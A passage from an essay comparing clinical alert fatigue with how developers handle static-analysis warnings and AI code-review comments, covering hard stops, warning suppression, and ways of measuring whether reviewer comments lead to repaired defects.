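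The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are weak evidence of whether they were right to do so. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended". *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) cites a study that checked whether clinicians who gave this reason did monitor the patient, and found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases. People choosing a reason from a menu may mainly pick whichever option lets them continue fastest.

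Counting only clicks can also understate how often clinicians act on alerts. A doctor may dismiss an alert and lower the dose an hour later. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that measured acceptance both by clicks in the alert and by later changes in the record. Using the record raised measured acceptance from 26% to 41% in one study, from 40% to 66% in another, and from 18% to 47% in the third. The higher figures may overstate acceptance, since some doctors would have made the change without an alert. A developer who dismisses the warning about `getUser(id).email` and adds a null check in the next commit would create the same measurement problem.

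### Workload, repetition and familiarity

Alert fatigue might arise because clinicians have too much to do, because too many of their alerts are uninformative, or because any alert loses its effect once people are used to it. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians had received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.3 million reminders suggesting care such as vaccines and cancer screening.

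Workload made no detectable difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders. Those with more visits than the median accepted 21.8%, and those with fewer accepted 20.6%. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative fall in acceptance, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more reminder per visit.

About a quarter of reminders were repeats for the same clinician and patient within a year. For every five percentage points that this share rose, acceptance also fell by 10%, for example from 20% to 18%. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of the repeats of reminders they had overridden the first time. Drug alerts showed similar patterns, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance could not fall much further.

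Ignoring reminders may cause clinicians to receive more of them, rather than the other way around, because a reminder about a missing vaccine can come back if the clinician does nothing. Ancker and colleagues also did not directly measure whether alerts were useful, and treated repetition as a sign that an alert was not useful. They cite an earlier review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

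The evidence on whether clinicians accept alerts less as they become familiar with them is mixed. Only six new reminders had been in use long enough, with enough clinicians, to test this. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for just one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, and that may be because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But a study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

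Avoiding repeated code warnings is probably more promising than changing their colour or wording to make them look new. A developer who has explained why `getUser(id).email` is safe should not have to explain it again on the next pull request.

### What hospitals achieved by redesigning alerts

The simplest redesign is to remove useless alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The drop was modest, but the pharmacists also had fewer alerts to read. A few rules can cause much of the burden. In the study of very severe alerts, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for 49.8% of the alerts.

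Hospitals also sort alerts into tiers, so that only the most dangerous drug combinations produce the most forceful alerts. Paterno and colleagues compared one hospital that did this with another that did not. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports that clinicians in their study accepted 100% of the most severe alerts with tiering and 34% without it. The 100% rate suggests that clinicians could not override top-tier alerts. If so, the comparison shows the effect of preventing overrides more than the effect of sorting alerts by severity.

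A newer study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, has figures for three tiers at one specialist hospital:

| Tier | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.91% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 0.99% |

The hospital assigned different kinds of problem to each tier, so the gap between tiers is not due only to how forceful the alerts were. But the 52,146 reminders led to only 517 interceptions, so the hospital could probably have left out most of the reminders. It kept the mandatory tier small, at under 3% of all alerts.

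Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 articles on alert designs other than hard stops. They compared the designs using 22 studies that looked for changes in the patient's record. Prescribers accepted 38.67% of the advice in pop-ups that interrupted them and 61.57% of the advice that reached them in other ways. Sorting alerts into tiers, adding shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for each override did not seem to help. The only change that seemed to help was sending the alert to a pharmacist, who could then advise the prescriber.

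This comparison rests on 15 studies of pop-ups and only seven of the alternatives, four of which involved pharmacists. A pharmacist can also discard bad alerts before calling the doctor, which would raise the acceptance rate even if doctors were no more receptive to a pharmacist than to a pop-up. That filtering still benefits the hospital, although the pharmacist's time costs money. Facebook divides the work in the same way by sending its less certain security findings to an on-call engineer.

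Alerts can also reach the wrong person or appear at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that was meant to make staff check a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital, but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, participants said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. In *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025), a review of nine studies, general practitioners valued reminders as a safety net in a busy surgery but complained that having to respond disrupted their work, and some considered the constant interruption a risk to patients.

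Clinicians do respond to interrupting alerts that tell them something new about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% (calculated from the published counts) when the patient had not. Clinicians presumably gave more weight to a patient's experience of the drug than to a genetic prediction. A developer who knows that a line of code has run safely for years may likewise give little weight to a warning about it, unless the warning says what has changed.

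### A hard stop that worked too well

The best evidence on hard stops comes from a randomised trial in Philadelphia, led by Brian Strom and published in 2010. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can cause dangerous bleeding in people who take warfarin. The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians either to a nearly hard stop when they ordered both drugs or to usual practice. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

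Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that 57.2% of alerts succeeded in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the other group. But four patients in the hard-stop group did not receive one of the drugs when they needed it. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm. The university's review board ended the trial after six months.

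There were 342 alerts across both groups, so the hard stop delayed necessary treatment at least once in every 86 alerts. The hard stop may still have done more good than harm, since a serious bleed can kill. The trial cannot show whether it did, because it measured success by changes in prescribing, and some of the orders that clinicians abandoned may have been right for the patient.

### Kidney alerts and unexplained deaths

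An alert can also do harm without blocking anything. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a pop-up that warned clinicians when blood tests suggested a sudden loss of kidney function, which staff often miss because it causes no symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six American hospitals to have the alert displayed or kept silent. They did not ask for patients' consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect patients' welfare.

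Clinicians responded to the alerts by recording the diagnosis more often (for 70.0% of patients in the alert group and 63.0% in the other) and ordering slightly more tests and intravenous fluids. However, the alerts did not benefit patients. Within 14 days, 21.3% of those in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the others.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died (59 people), compared with 8.6% of those receiving usual care (33 people). At the four teaching hospitals, the alert group had slightly fewer deaths, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned to test whether results differed between hospitals, but they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data, so a chance result is more likely than if they had planned that split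 in advance. The changes in care did not seem to account for the deaths, and Wilson told Medical Xpress that there was no "one clear culprit" (*Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*, 2021).

The trial is a strong reason not to assume that an extra alert is harmless, though it does not prove that the alert killed anyone. One weakness of this alert was that it reported a problem with no proven treatment. In a later trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues tested alerts for patients taking drugs that could worsen the injury. According to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022), clinicians stopped more of these drugs, and one subgroup of patients did better. That subgroup benefit deserves the same caution as the deaths in the earlier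 trial.

Code warnings can also prompt harmful changes, such as the null check that would make a one-off script skip missing users.

### When a code warning may block a merge

A block has a different effect from an interrupting warning only when the developer would have overridden the warning. The case for blocking therefore depends on the share of real defects among the warnings developers would override, which is usually lower than the tool's overall precision.

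Suppose a null check produces 100 interrupting warnings, 90 of which point to real defects. Developers fix 85 of the real defects and override the other 5 warnings, along with all 10 false ones. The check's precision is 90%, but only a third of the overridden warnings are real. Turning the warning into a block would catch 5 more defects and hold up 10 sound changes.

Let *p* be the share of overridden warnings that are real, *L* the loss from merging a real defect, and *D* the cost of delaying a sound change. A block does more good than harm when

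*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

If merging the defect wastes 2 hours and clearing a mistaken block takes 1 hour, *p* must exceed 33% to justify a block. The null check only breaks even, so an interrupting warning would be enough. For a security hole that would take 1,000 hours to deal with, *p* needs to exceed only about 0.1%, so a block is easy to justify. But if the change repairs an outage and delaying it wastes 50 hours, *p* would have to exceed 96% to justify a block for the 2-hour defect.

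The formula assumes that a blocked developer repairs the defect properly, but some will change the code just enough to satisfy the check. The compliance rate is therefore a poor measure of a block, because blocking produces compliance close to 100% whether or not the warnings are right.

A team can estimate *p* by first running the check as an interrupting warning and having someone examine a sample of the overrides. The team should test an AI reviewer's comments the same way, and repeat the test after changing the model or the prompt, because either change can alter how often the reviewer rejects correct code.

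The team can also reduce *D*. A clear route to an exception, with someone available to approve it, might have shortened the delays in Philadelphia. An easy repair also helps. In *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, one expert argued that doctors should accept less risk from a drug combination when a convenient alternative exists. Google applies similar reasoning when it insists that compiler errors have easy fixes.

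Blocking is best kept for defects that would do serious damage and that developers still merge after an interrupting warning. Before adding a block, the team should check that developers who overrode the warning were usually wrong to do so, and make sure it can lift a mistaken block quickly.

### Where the comparison with hospitals fails

Clinicians often answer alerts during a consultation or while treating someone who is seriously ill. A pull request can usually wait an hour, so blocking one does less harm than blocking a clinician, and developers have more time to check the warning. Emergency fixes are the exception, and a team may want different rules for them.

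Software mistakes are also easier to undo than medication errors. A team can reverse a faulty change before release, and often afterwards, but a hospital cannot take back a dose it has given. This weakens the case for blocking ordinary defects, such as a crash that affects one request, but not the case for blocking changes that delete records or expose customers' data, because later repairs cannot fully undo that harm.

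Hospital alerts also tend to concern risks that may be worth taking. Two drugs can interact and still be the best treatment for a particular patient, so a medically correct rule will often produce alerts that doctors rightly override. Some code warnings involve a similar judgement, but others concern questions of fact, such as whether `getUser(id)` can return null on line 42. Developers will probably override correct warnings of this second kind less often than doctors override drug alerts.

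In a hospital, the patient bears most of the harm whether a clinician ignores a true alert or a hard stop delays necessary treatment. In software, a mistaken block mostly wastes the developer's time, while a merged defect may harm users who had no say in the decision. Developers may therefore object to blocks that would be worthwhile for users. The values of *L* and *D* should count users' losses, including those from waiting for a repair that a mistaken block has delayed.

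## Handling warnings the developer rejects

Suppose a tool warns about `getUser(id).email` although a working `userExists` check comes just before it. A developer who thinks the warning is wrong can respond in at least six ways.

| Response | Cost to the developer | Cost to later readers of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Almost none | Someone else may investigate the same false alarm |
| Dismiss it once | A click, repeated if the warning comes back | They may not learn why it was safe to dismiss |
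| Suppress it in code or configuration | A minute or two | Clutter, and possibly hidden defects |
| Report it to the tool's makers | Several minutes, often with no immediate benefit | None, and they benefit if the makers fix the rule |
| Argue with an AI reviewer | Writing a reply and checking the answer | A longer thread to read, though it may record the reason |
| Change sound code to silence the tool | Editing and testing | Code that may be harder to follow, or newly broken |

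A suppression comment is visible to anyone reading that part of the file, but a configuration file can switch off a rule for a whole package without leaving any sign in the code. Some tools can also hide every existing warning at once. PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026) recommends this for a team that has just adopted the analyser and wants to start with new code. The old warnings stay hidden until somebody returns to them.

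### Google's "Not useful" button

Google made reporting a bad warning almost as easy as dismissing it. Each Tricorder warning in code review has a "Not useful" button. A developer who clicks it can send a bug report to the author of the analyser, with the details of the warning already filled in.

The Tricorder team watches for analysers with a high rate of "Not useful" clicks, particularly compared with how often reviewers ask for fixes to their warnings. If an analyser's authors don't work on the problem, the team disables it. The comparison protects popular analysers. One with 50 "Not useful" clicks and 2,000 requests for fixes is probably worth keeping, while one with 20 clicks and 10 requests probably isn't. Google puts the overall rate of effective false positives at just under 5%.

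Developers sometimes reject a correct warning because its wording is unclear. One check flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function, which recognised only the placeholder `%s`. Developers who had used other placeholders saw as many placeholders as arguments and reported the warning as wrong. The team received these reports every week until it changed the message to say that the function accepts only `%s`. A team should therefore read the reports before it withdraws a checker.

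After Google removed personal settings, it also learned from the complaints that an HTML checker was almost never helpful. Most people who wrote HTML had hidden it, and Google turned it off for everyone.

### Why developers suppress warnings

*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 7,357 suppressions, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines, in the code of 46 popular Python projects that use the analyser Pylint. Fourteen of the projects had none, and one had 3,200. *Quieting the Static* covers 1,425 Java projects that use FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs. Only 168 had suppressions in configuration files, and 91 had them in the code.

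The two studies report different shares of suppressions due to false positives, and much of the gap may come from how they define the term. Hu and colleagues attribute 34% of suppressed warnings to false positives, while *Quieting the Static* reports 5% for configuration files and 4% for code. However, *Quieting the Static* has a separate category for warnings where the tool recognised a pattern correctly but made a wrong assumption about the case. Many developers would also call these false positives, and they account for 40% of its configuration sample and 34% of its code sample.

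The studies agree that developers also suppress warnings they believe are correct. *Quieting the Static* classed 27% of the configuration sample and 34% of the code sample as technical debt, meaning real, unfixed problems. Hu and colleagues analysed why developers suppressed warnings, but more than half of the warnings in that analysis came from student projects. In the professional Python projects, 49% of the suppressed warnings reflected a developer's decision, such as keeping a naming convention or skipping a laborious fix, and 31% were false positives.

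If a developer suppresses a warning without recording why, a later reader cannot tell whether the warning was a false positive or pointed to a crash that somebody meant to fix after the release.

### Suppressions that outlive their cause

Hu and colleagues studied ten of the Python projects in more detail. Of the 1,873 suppressions in the latest versions, 952 (50.8%) no longer hid any warning. This can happen when a developer fixes a problem but forgets to delete the comment. In 99 of the useless suppressions, the comment referred to a rule that Pylint had since renamed.

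A useless suppression is mostly clutter, but it can start hiding warnings again when the code changes. Hu and colleagues traced 1,537 suppressions over time and found 59 that later hid at least 184 additional warnings. Six of the 59 had been useless in between. One suppression near the top of a file originally hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all about a different attribute and at least 264 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person who edited the file when the new warnings appeared had not added the suppression.

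Suppressions covering a whole file accounted for 34 of the 59 cases, although they made up only about 6% of the suppressions in the latest versions. Single-line suppressions made up 55% of the total but accounted for only four cases. The researchers did not check how many of the hidden warnings were real defects, and many may have been trivial.

Tools can automatically find useless suppressions, which are those that suppress no warnings. Pylint has an option for this, but it is off by default. In *RFR*, a message on a Java developers' mailing list, Joelsson (2025) quotes a proposal by Archie Cobbs to make the Java compiler warn about such suppressions.

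### Arguing with an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer can respond to a developer's objection, sometimes with a better suggestion. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) describes a reviewer that proposed a strict check, conceded a senior developer's point about rounding, and offered a more tolerant version, which the developer adopted.

Cynthia and colleagues classified only 39 of their 470 discussions as challenges to the AI's comment. In 12 of these, the developer questioned the comment's claim or asked the AI to check again. Core developers, the most active fifth of each project's contributors, took part in 11 of those 12 discussions but in only 60% of the whole sample. Less active contributors accepted the AI's comment in 32% of their discussions, compared with 19% for core developers. The less active contributors may have received better comments, but they may also have known too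 little about the project to object.

When a developer rejects a warning, a language model can produce a second plausible argument for it as easily as the first, and the developer has to check both. It is usually quicker to ask the model for an input that makes the program fail, or a test that demonstrates the defect, and run it.

### False positives that persuade

False positives may do more harm than wasting the time needed to reject them. *False positive identification rate* (iabervon, 2026), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, raises this concern in a discussion of Sashiko, an AI reviewer for changes to the Linux kernel. If a reviewer catches half the bugs but its other comments lead developers to introduce twice as many, the code gets worse. Another reader, Paf, thought the worry was overblown, having never seen Sashiko firmly report a bug and be wrong.

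Rule-based tools can also give harmful advice. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a Java class in which the analyser SonarQube reported the private field `enchantName` as unused. SonarQube's documentation said to remove such fields. But the class relied on Lombok, a library that generated the class's constructor from its fields, and another part of the program passed `enchantName` to that constructor. Removing the field would have changed the constructor and broken the program. A later version of SonarQube recognises this case.

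A fix can be risky even when the warning is correct. Google gives the example of code that nothing calls. A developer could silence the warning by adding a call, but then untested code would start running.

Joos and colleagues' CodeCureAgent uses a language model to classify a warning as true or false, then either repairs the code or suppresses the warning. It then builds the program, checks that the warning is gone and no new ones have appeared, and runs the tests. The researchers inspected 291 of its results and judged 91.8% of the decisions correct. The final checks do little to catch a mistaken suppression, because suppressing a warning about a real defect also makes the warning disappear and doesn't affect the tests.

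### How often a review breaks sound code

There seem to be no direct measurements of how often human developers damage correct code after a wrong AI comment. The closest evidence comes from AI models that revise code themselves. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write solutions to 116 programming problems and another review each draft and submit a final version. The reviewer could not run the code.

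| Writer | Reviewer | Sound drafts broken | Faulty drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 13 of 106 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 106 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 83 | 26 of 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 6 of 83 | 21 of 33 |

Reviewing with GPT-5.5 made Claude's code worse overall. Most of Claude's drafts were already correct, so the reviewer had more opportunities to introduce mistakes than to fix them. In a real project, the author could reject the reviewer's changes, and the tests might catch some of the mistakes.

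Other studies also found that models tend to change correct code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports that coding agents asked to review a change with no defect usually edited it anyway, though unnecessary edits may be harmless. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) tested older models and found that they made incorrect suggestions for up to 24.8% of correct code blocks.

Newer AI reviewers may report fewer nonexistent defects. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 27 cases in which Claude 5.5 models rejected a correct patch. Only one rejection cited a defect that does not occur. In 18 cases, the defect was real but was also in the project's official fix, and in five it was outside the issue the patch was meant to solve. A developer who acted on these comments would mostly be making the change larger, which can introduce bugs and takes time the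 developer may not have planned to spend.

### Rejections stored as instructions

An AI reviewer doesn't normally learn from a rejection, because the underlying model stays the same. To make a rejection last, a developer can add it to a file of instructions, or the tool can save the developer's reply as a note and give it to the model with later code changes. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 32% of developers reported incorrect comments caused by the AI reviewer's lack of unwritten project knowledge, and 25% reported feeding corrections back into its instructions or context.

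One person's mistake can affect everyone's reviews. Suppose a developer rejects the warning about `getUser(id).email` and the tool stores this note: "Do not report missing users after `getUser`; we always check first." The note is true of the code the developer was working on, but a month later a colleague writes a nightly job that calls `getUser` without a check. The AI reviewer may not report the problem, and the colleague can't tell that a note suppressed the warning.

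Such a note is harder to audit than an ordinary suppression. Pylint can list every warning that its suppressions hide, which is how Hu and colleagues found the useless suppressions. A note in prose has no exact scope, and the model may apply it too widely or ignore it. To find out what the note hides, a team has to run the reviewer on the same changes with and without it, preferably several times, because the model's comments can vary between runs.

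When a developer rejects a warning, it is safer to store the fact that explains the rejection than an instruction not to warn. For example, the note "The receipt page calls `userExists` before `getUser`" justifies suppressing the warning for that page but not for the nightly job. A second person should also approve the note before it applies to the whole project, as a second reviewer at Tencent rechecks rejected warnings.

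### A procedure for suppressing a warning

Before suppressing a warning, the developer should see whether the tool can be given the fact it lacks. Some languages have annotations that declare whether a value may be null, for example, and *Quieting the Static* suggests using them to guide the analysis. If that doesn't work, the developer can record four things with the suppression:

1. **Scope:** the rule and the smallest piece of code that needs the exception, ideally one line.
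2. **Reason:** whether the warning is false, harmless or a real problem left for later, with the fact that supports this.
3. **Owner:** a team, because the person who wrote the suppression may leave.
4. **Expiry:** a date, and any event that would make the reason untrue.

For the running example, the record might look like this:

```text
// suppress NULL_DEREF on the next line only
// reason: false warning; userExists(id) has already run
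// owner: payments team
// expires: 1 April 2027, or if the userExists check changes
sendReceipt(getUser(id).email)
```

The same four entries work for a note stored for an AI reviewer. If a fault in the tool caused the false positive, the owner should also report the fault and check after each upgrade whether the suppression is still needed. The SonarQube warning about `enchantName` would have needed a suppression only until the version that recognised Lombok.

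Hu and colleagues suggest that tools show suppressed warnings again after a certain time, so that developers can reconsider them. When a suppression expires, the warning should go to its owner, who can fix the code, delete a suppression that no longer hides anything, or renew it after checking that the reason still holds. The expiry should not block merges, because a developer in a hurry would probably just change the date, as some clinicians pick whichever override reason lets them continue.

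## Measuring how developers respond

Suppose an AI reviewer comments that `getUser(id).email` will crash when a user is missing. The developer replies "good catch", closes the thread and merges the change without editing the line. The comment counts as a success if we measure positive replies or closed threads, but not if we measure code changes.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
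| Reply | The author answers the comment | Authors who silently fix the defect, and those who never read the comment |
| Acceptance | The author agrees or promises a fix | Broken promises, and fixes made without a reply |
| Resolution | Someone closes the thread or labels it resolved | Whether the code changed |
| Code changed nearby | Someone later edits the same lines or file | Fixes made elsewhere, and whether the edit had anything to do with the comment |
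| Defect repaired | The code no longer has the defect | Whether the author would have found it anyway |
| Defect prevented | A defect would have reached users and didn't | Nobody can observe this in a single change, so it takes a comparison group |

The first four are cheap to collect, and most published figures on AI reviewers use one of them.

### Replies to CodeRabbit

Lin and colleagues collected 332,693 comments CodeRabbit left in 239 open-source projects up to September 2025 and analysed the 31,073 that received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of these, rejected 56.3%, and raised the other 7.3% with a colleague. The accepted share grew by about half a percentage point a month.

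Only 9.3% of CodeRabbit's comments had replies, so these percentages leave out most of them. The 11,297 known acceptances are 3.4% of all comments. If developers had also made the suggested change for every comment without a reply, the acceptance rate would be 94%. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone can't narrow the range. Developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree, because those who agree can just fix the code. They may also have never read many of the comments.

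The researchers labelled 297 replies by hand and used GPT-5.1 for the rest, after finding that its labels agreed well with their own. They told it to count a reply as discussion only if the developer tagged another person. A reply asking CodeRabbit to explain its comment would probably count as a rejection, so the rejection rate may be somewhat too high.

Developers gave these main reasons for the 17,500 rejections:

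| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The reported problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred their own way of writing the code | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem or was doing so | 4.7% |

According to the developers, about 24% of the comments with replies were false positives in the strict sense. In 43.4% of these, CodeRabbit had misinterpreted the code directly under review, so giving it more files might not have helped.

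The overall rejection rate can hide differences in why developers reject each kind of comment. Developers rejected 56.2% of comments about how the program works and 56.7% of those about how easy it is to maintain. But they considered 35.1% of the comments about how the program works invalid, compared with 25.1% of the maintenance comments. Maintenance comments more often clashed with what the developer wanted. One developer turned down a suggestion to add error handling because the code was a prototype. Knowing the purpose of the code might have prevented that rejection, but better analysis would not have.

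### Predicting rejections

Lin and colleagues also trained small language models to predict rejections, so that a tool could withhold comments developers would not want. The best model had 68% precision and 87% recall. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, was 76%.

That score is less impressive than it looks. If developers reject 56.3% of comments, a program that always predicts rejection has 56.3% precision, 100% recall and an F1 score of 72%.

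Using the best model as a filter would also withhold more than half of the comments that developers had some use for. Of 1,000 comments with replies, developers would reject about 563 and accept or discuss the other 437. The filter would withhold about 490 of the rejected comments and 230 of the others.

A filter trained on developers' replies will also learn to hide correct warnings that they habitually dismiss.

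### Labels at Beko

Requiring developers to respond to every comment avoids having to interpret silence. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied three software projects at Beko, a home appliance company that used a reviewer built on GPT-4. Developers had to label each comment on their changes to the main version of the code. Of 1,408 labelled comments, they marked 73.8% "Resolved", meaning they had made the suggested change. They marked 21.3% "Won't fix" and the rest "Closed". The "Resolved" share was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

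Some developers may have picked whichever label let them continue, as clinicians may do with override reasons. The researchers acknowledge that some may have chosen "Resolved" without following the suggestion.

The average time to close a pull request also rose after Beko introduced the tool, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. It rose in two projects but fell by almost half in the third. Human reviewers left about as many comments as before (0.28 per pull request, down from 0.31), while the tool added an average of 3.65.

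Code authors may have spent the extra time repairing real defects or dealing with useless comments. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at Beko may also have contributed. Of 22 developers who answered a survey, 14 reported a minor improvement in code quality, but the study did not count defects.

### Looking for changes in the code

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* measured developers' responses by what they did to the code instead of what they said. It compared 4,486 comments from four AI tools with 1,166 from people on the same 51 projects. The study used one language model to judge whether each comment made a specific suggestion, and another to judge whether later edits to the same file carried it out.

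Developers carried out suggestions in 60% of the human comments and in 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool. These are shares of all comments, including praise and vague advice. Among comments with a specific suggestion, the share is about 75% for humans and about 25% for the best tool, so a large gap remains.

Differences in contributors' experience do not seem to explain the gap. Human reviewers commented mostly on the work of less experienced contributors, who were also the most likely to follow AI suggestions. But even the newest contributors acted on 80% of specific human suggestions, compared with 16% of AI ones. The tools were early ones, though, and many of their comments came from GPT-3.5.

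The method can undercount or overcount the comments that lead to changes. If a developer responded to the warning about `getUser(id).email` by changing `getUser` in another file, the method would count the comment as ignored. If the developer had already planned to add the null check, the method would wrongly attribute the change to the comment.

Atlassian reports that developers resolved 36–43% of its Rovo Dev reviewer's comments about readability, bugs and maintainability, and a smaller share of those about design. It describes a comment as resolved when a developer changes the code in response. According to Lin and colleagues, the underlying research inferred this from code changes near the comment, so the figures may include unrelated edits. They also come from the company that makes the tool.

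### Reviewers as a filter at Mozilla and Ubisoft

Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, gave 59 reviewers at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft a tool built on GPT-4o that suggested review comments. Reviewers could publish each comment, edit and publish it, or ignore it, so they decided which AI comments the code's author would see.

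Reviewers published 8.1% of the comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. Adding the comments they marked as useful tips for themselves or the developer raises these figures to 23.0% and 28.3%. Ubisoft reviewers saw 410 comments but never evaluated them, and the Ubisoft figures count these as ignored. Leaving them out raises the share published at Ubisoft to 11.0%.

At Ubisoft, reviewers chose which of the AI tool's comments to publish. Authors revised their code after 74% of the published AI comments and 73% of human ones. Counting all the comments the tool wrote, the rate was 7%. The 74% therefore reflects the reviewers' judgement as much as the quality of the tool's comments.

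Checking the comments took a median of 43 seconds per change at Ubisoft. Of the 37 reviewers who answered a survey, 23 said they would use such a tool at least sometimes after the trial. Many found the comments useful enough to keep seeing, even though they published few of them.

### Why these rates cannot be ranked

| Source | Rate | Comments counted | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
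| Cihan and colleagues | 73.8% | Those that authors labelled | The author chooses "Resolved" |
| Atlassian | 36–43% | Those on three kinds of problem | The code changes in response |
| Lin and colleagues | 36.4% | Those with a reply | The reply expresses agreement |
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | 0.9–19.2% | English comments on merged changes | Later edits to the file carry out a suggestion |
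| Olewicki and colleagues | 7.2–8.1% | Those shown to reviewers | The reviewer publishes the comment |

The tenfold difference between Beko's and Ubisoft's results does not measure how much better Beko's tool was, because every comment at Beko went straight to the author, while a reviewer at Ubisoft first discarded most comments. A fair comparison would run both tools on the same changes, with the same people responding and the same definition of success.

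CodeRabbit appears in two rows because the 19.2% is for one of its older tools. The higher figure, 36.4%, may reflect a better product, different projects, or just the difference between agreeing with a comment and editing the code.

Even a fair comparison of acceptance rates could favour the wrong tool. At Mozilla and Ubisoft, reviewers published about 18% of comments that suggested tidying the code and about 5% of comments about how the code worked. A team could therefore raise its tool's acceptance rate by having it suggest more tidying, even if the tool found no more defects.

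### A closed thread and a repaired defect

A closed thread can also hide a defect that is still there. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and four edits follow:

1. The author reformats the line. The comment now refers to an outdated version, but the function still accepts −3.
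2. The author adds a check that rejects negative numbers. The reviewer's example now works, but the function still accepts zero.
3. The author moves the check into a helper function that also rejects zero, which repairs the defect.
4. Someone edits the helper, and the function accepts zero again.

Someone could have closed the thread after any of these edits, but the defect was absent only after the third.

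Alenezi built 441 histories like this from small Python programs and tested ways of deciding whether a defect was gone. Treating a defect as resolved as soon as the lines the reviewer commented on changed gave the wrong answer for 72.9% of the versions that still had the defect. Running the reviewer's example after every edit reduced this to 37%, and running three test cases reduced it to 11%. Testing only until the first success missed every defect that came back.

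These percentages depend on the mix of edits that Alenezi built into the histories, so they don't estimate how many closed threads on GitHub concern defects that are still unrepaired. The experiment does show why the share of threads resolved can't stand in for the share of defects repaired. To measure repairs, a team needs to record which version of the code someone checked and what test it passed, and repeat the test when related code changes.

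Tests don't settle every case, because people can disagree about what a comment asked for. Two separately written sets of tests gave different results for 92 of the 1,284 versions.

Some tools now determine automatically whether a defect is gone. A resolution rate that includes these results is partly the tool's assessment of its own work. Alenezi notes that the method GitHub's Copilot uses to resolve comments automatically is not public.

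### When a low response rate means alert fatigue

Hospitals have worried about alert fatigue for years, but researchers there have rarely defined how to measure it, so it may be premature for teams to blame it when developers ignore many comments. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to tell whether fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue.

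The reviews most often reported how many alerts clinicians received and how many they overrode or accepted. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Without that information, even a high override rate, such as the roughly 80% for drug interaction alerts, is not evidence of fatigue.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained fall from an established baseline in the rate of appropriate responses. By this measure, developers who have always ignored a certain kind of warning are not showing fatigue, and neither are those who learn to dismiss a rule that is usually wrong.

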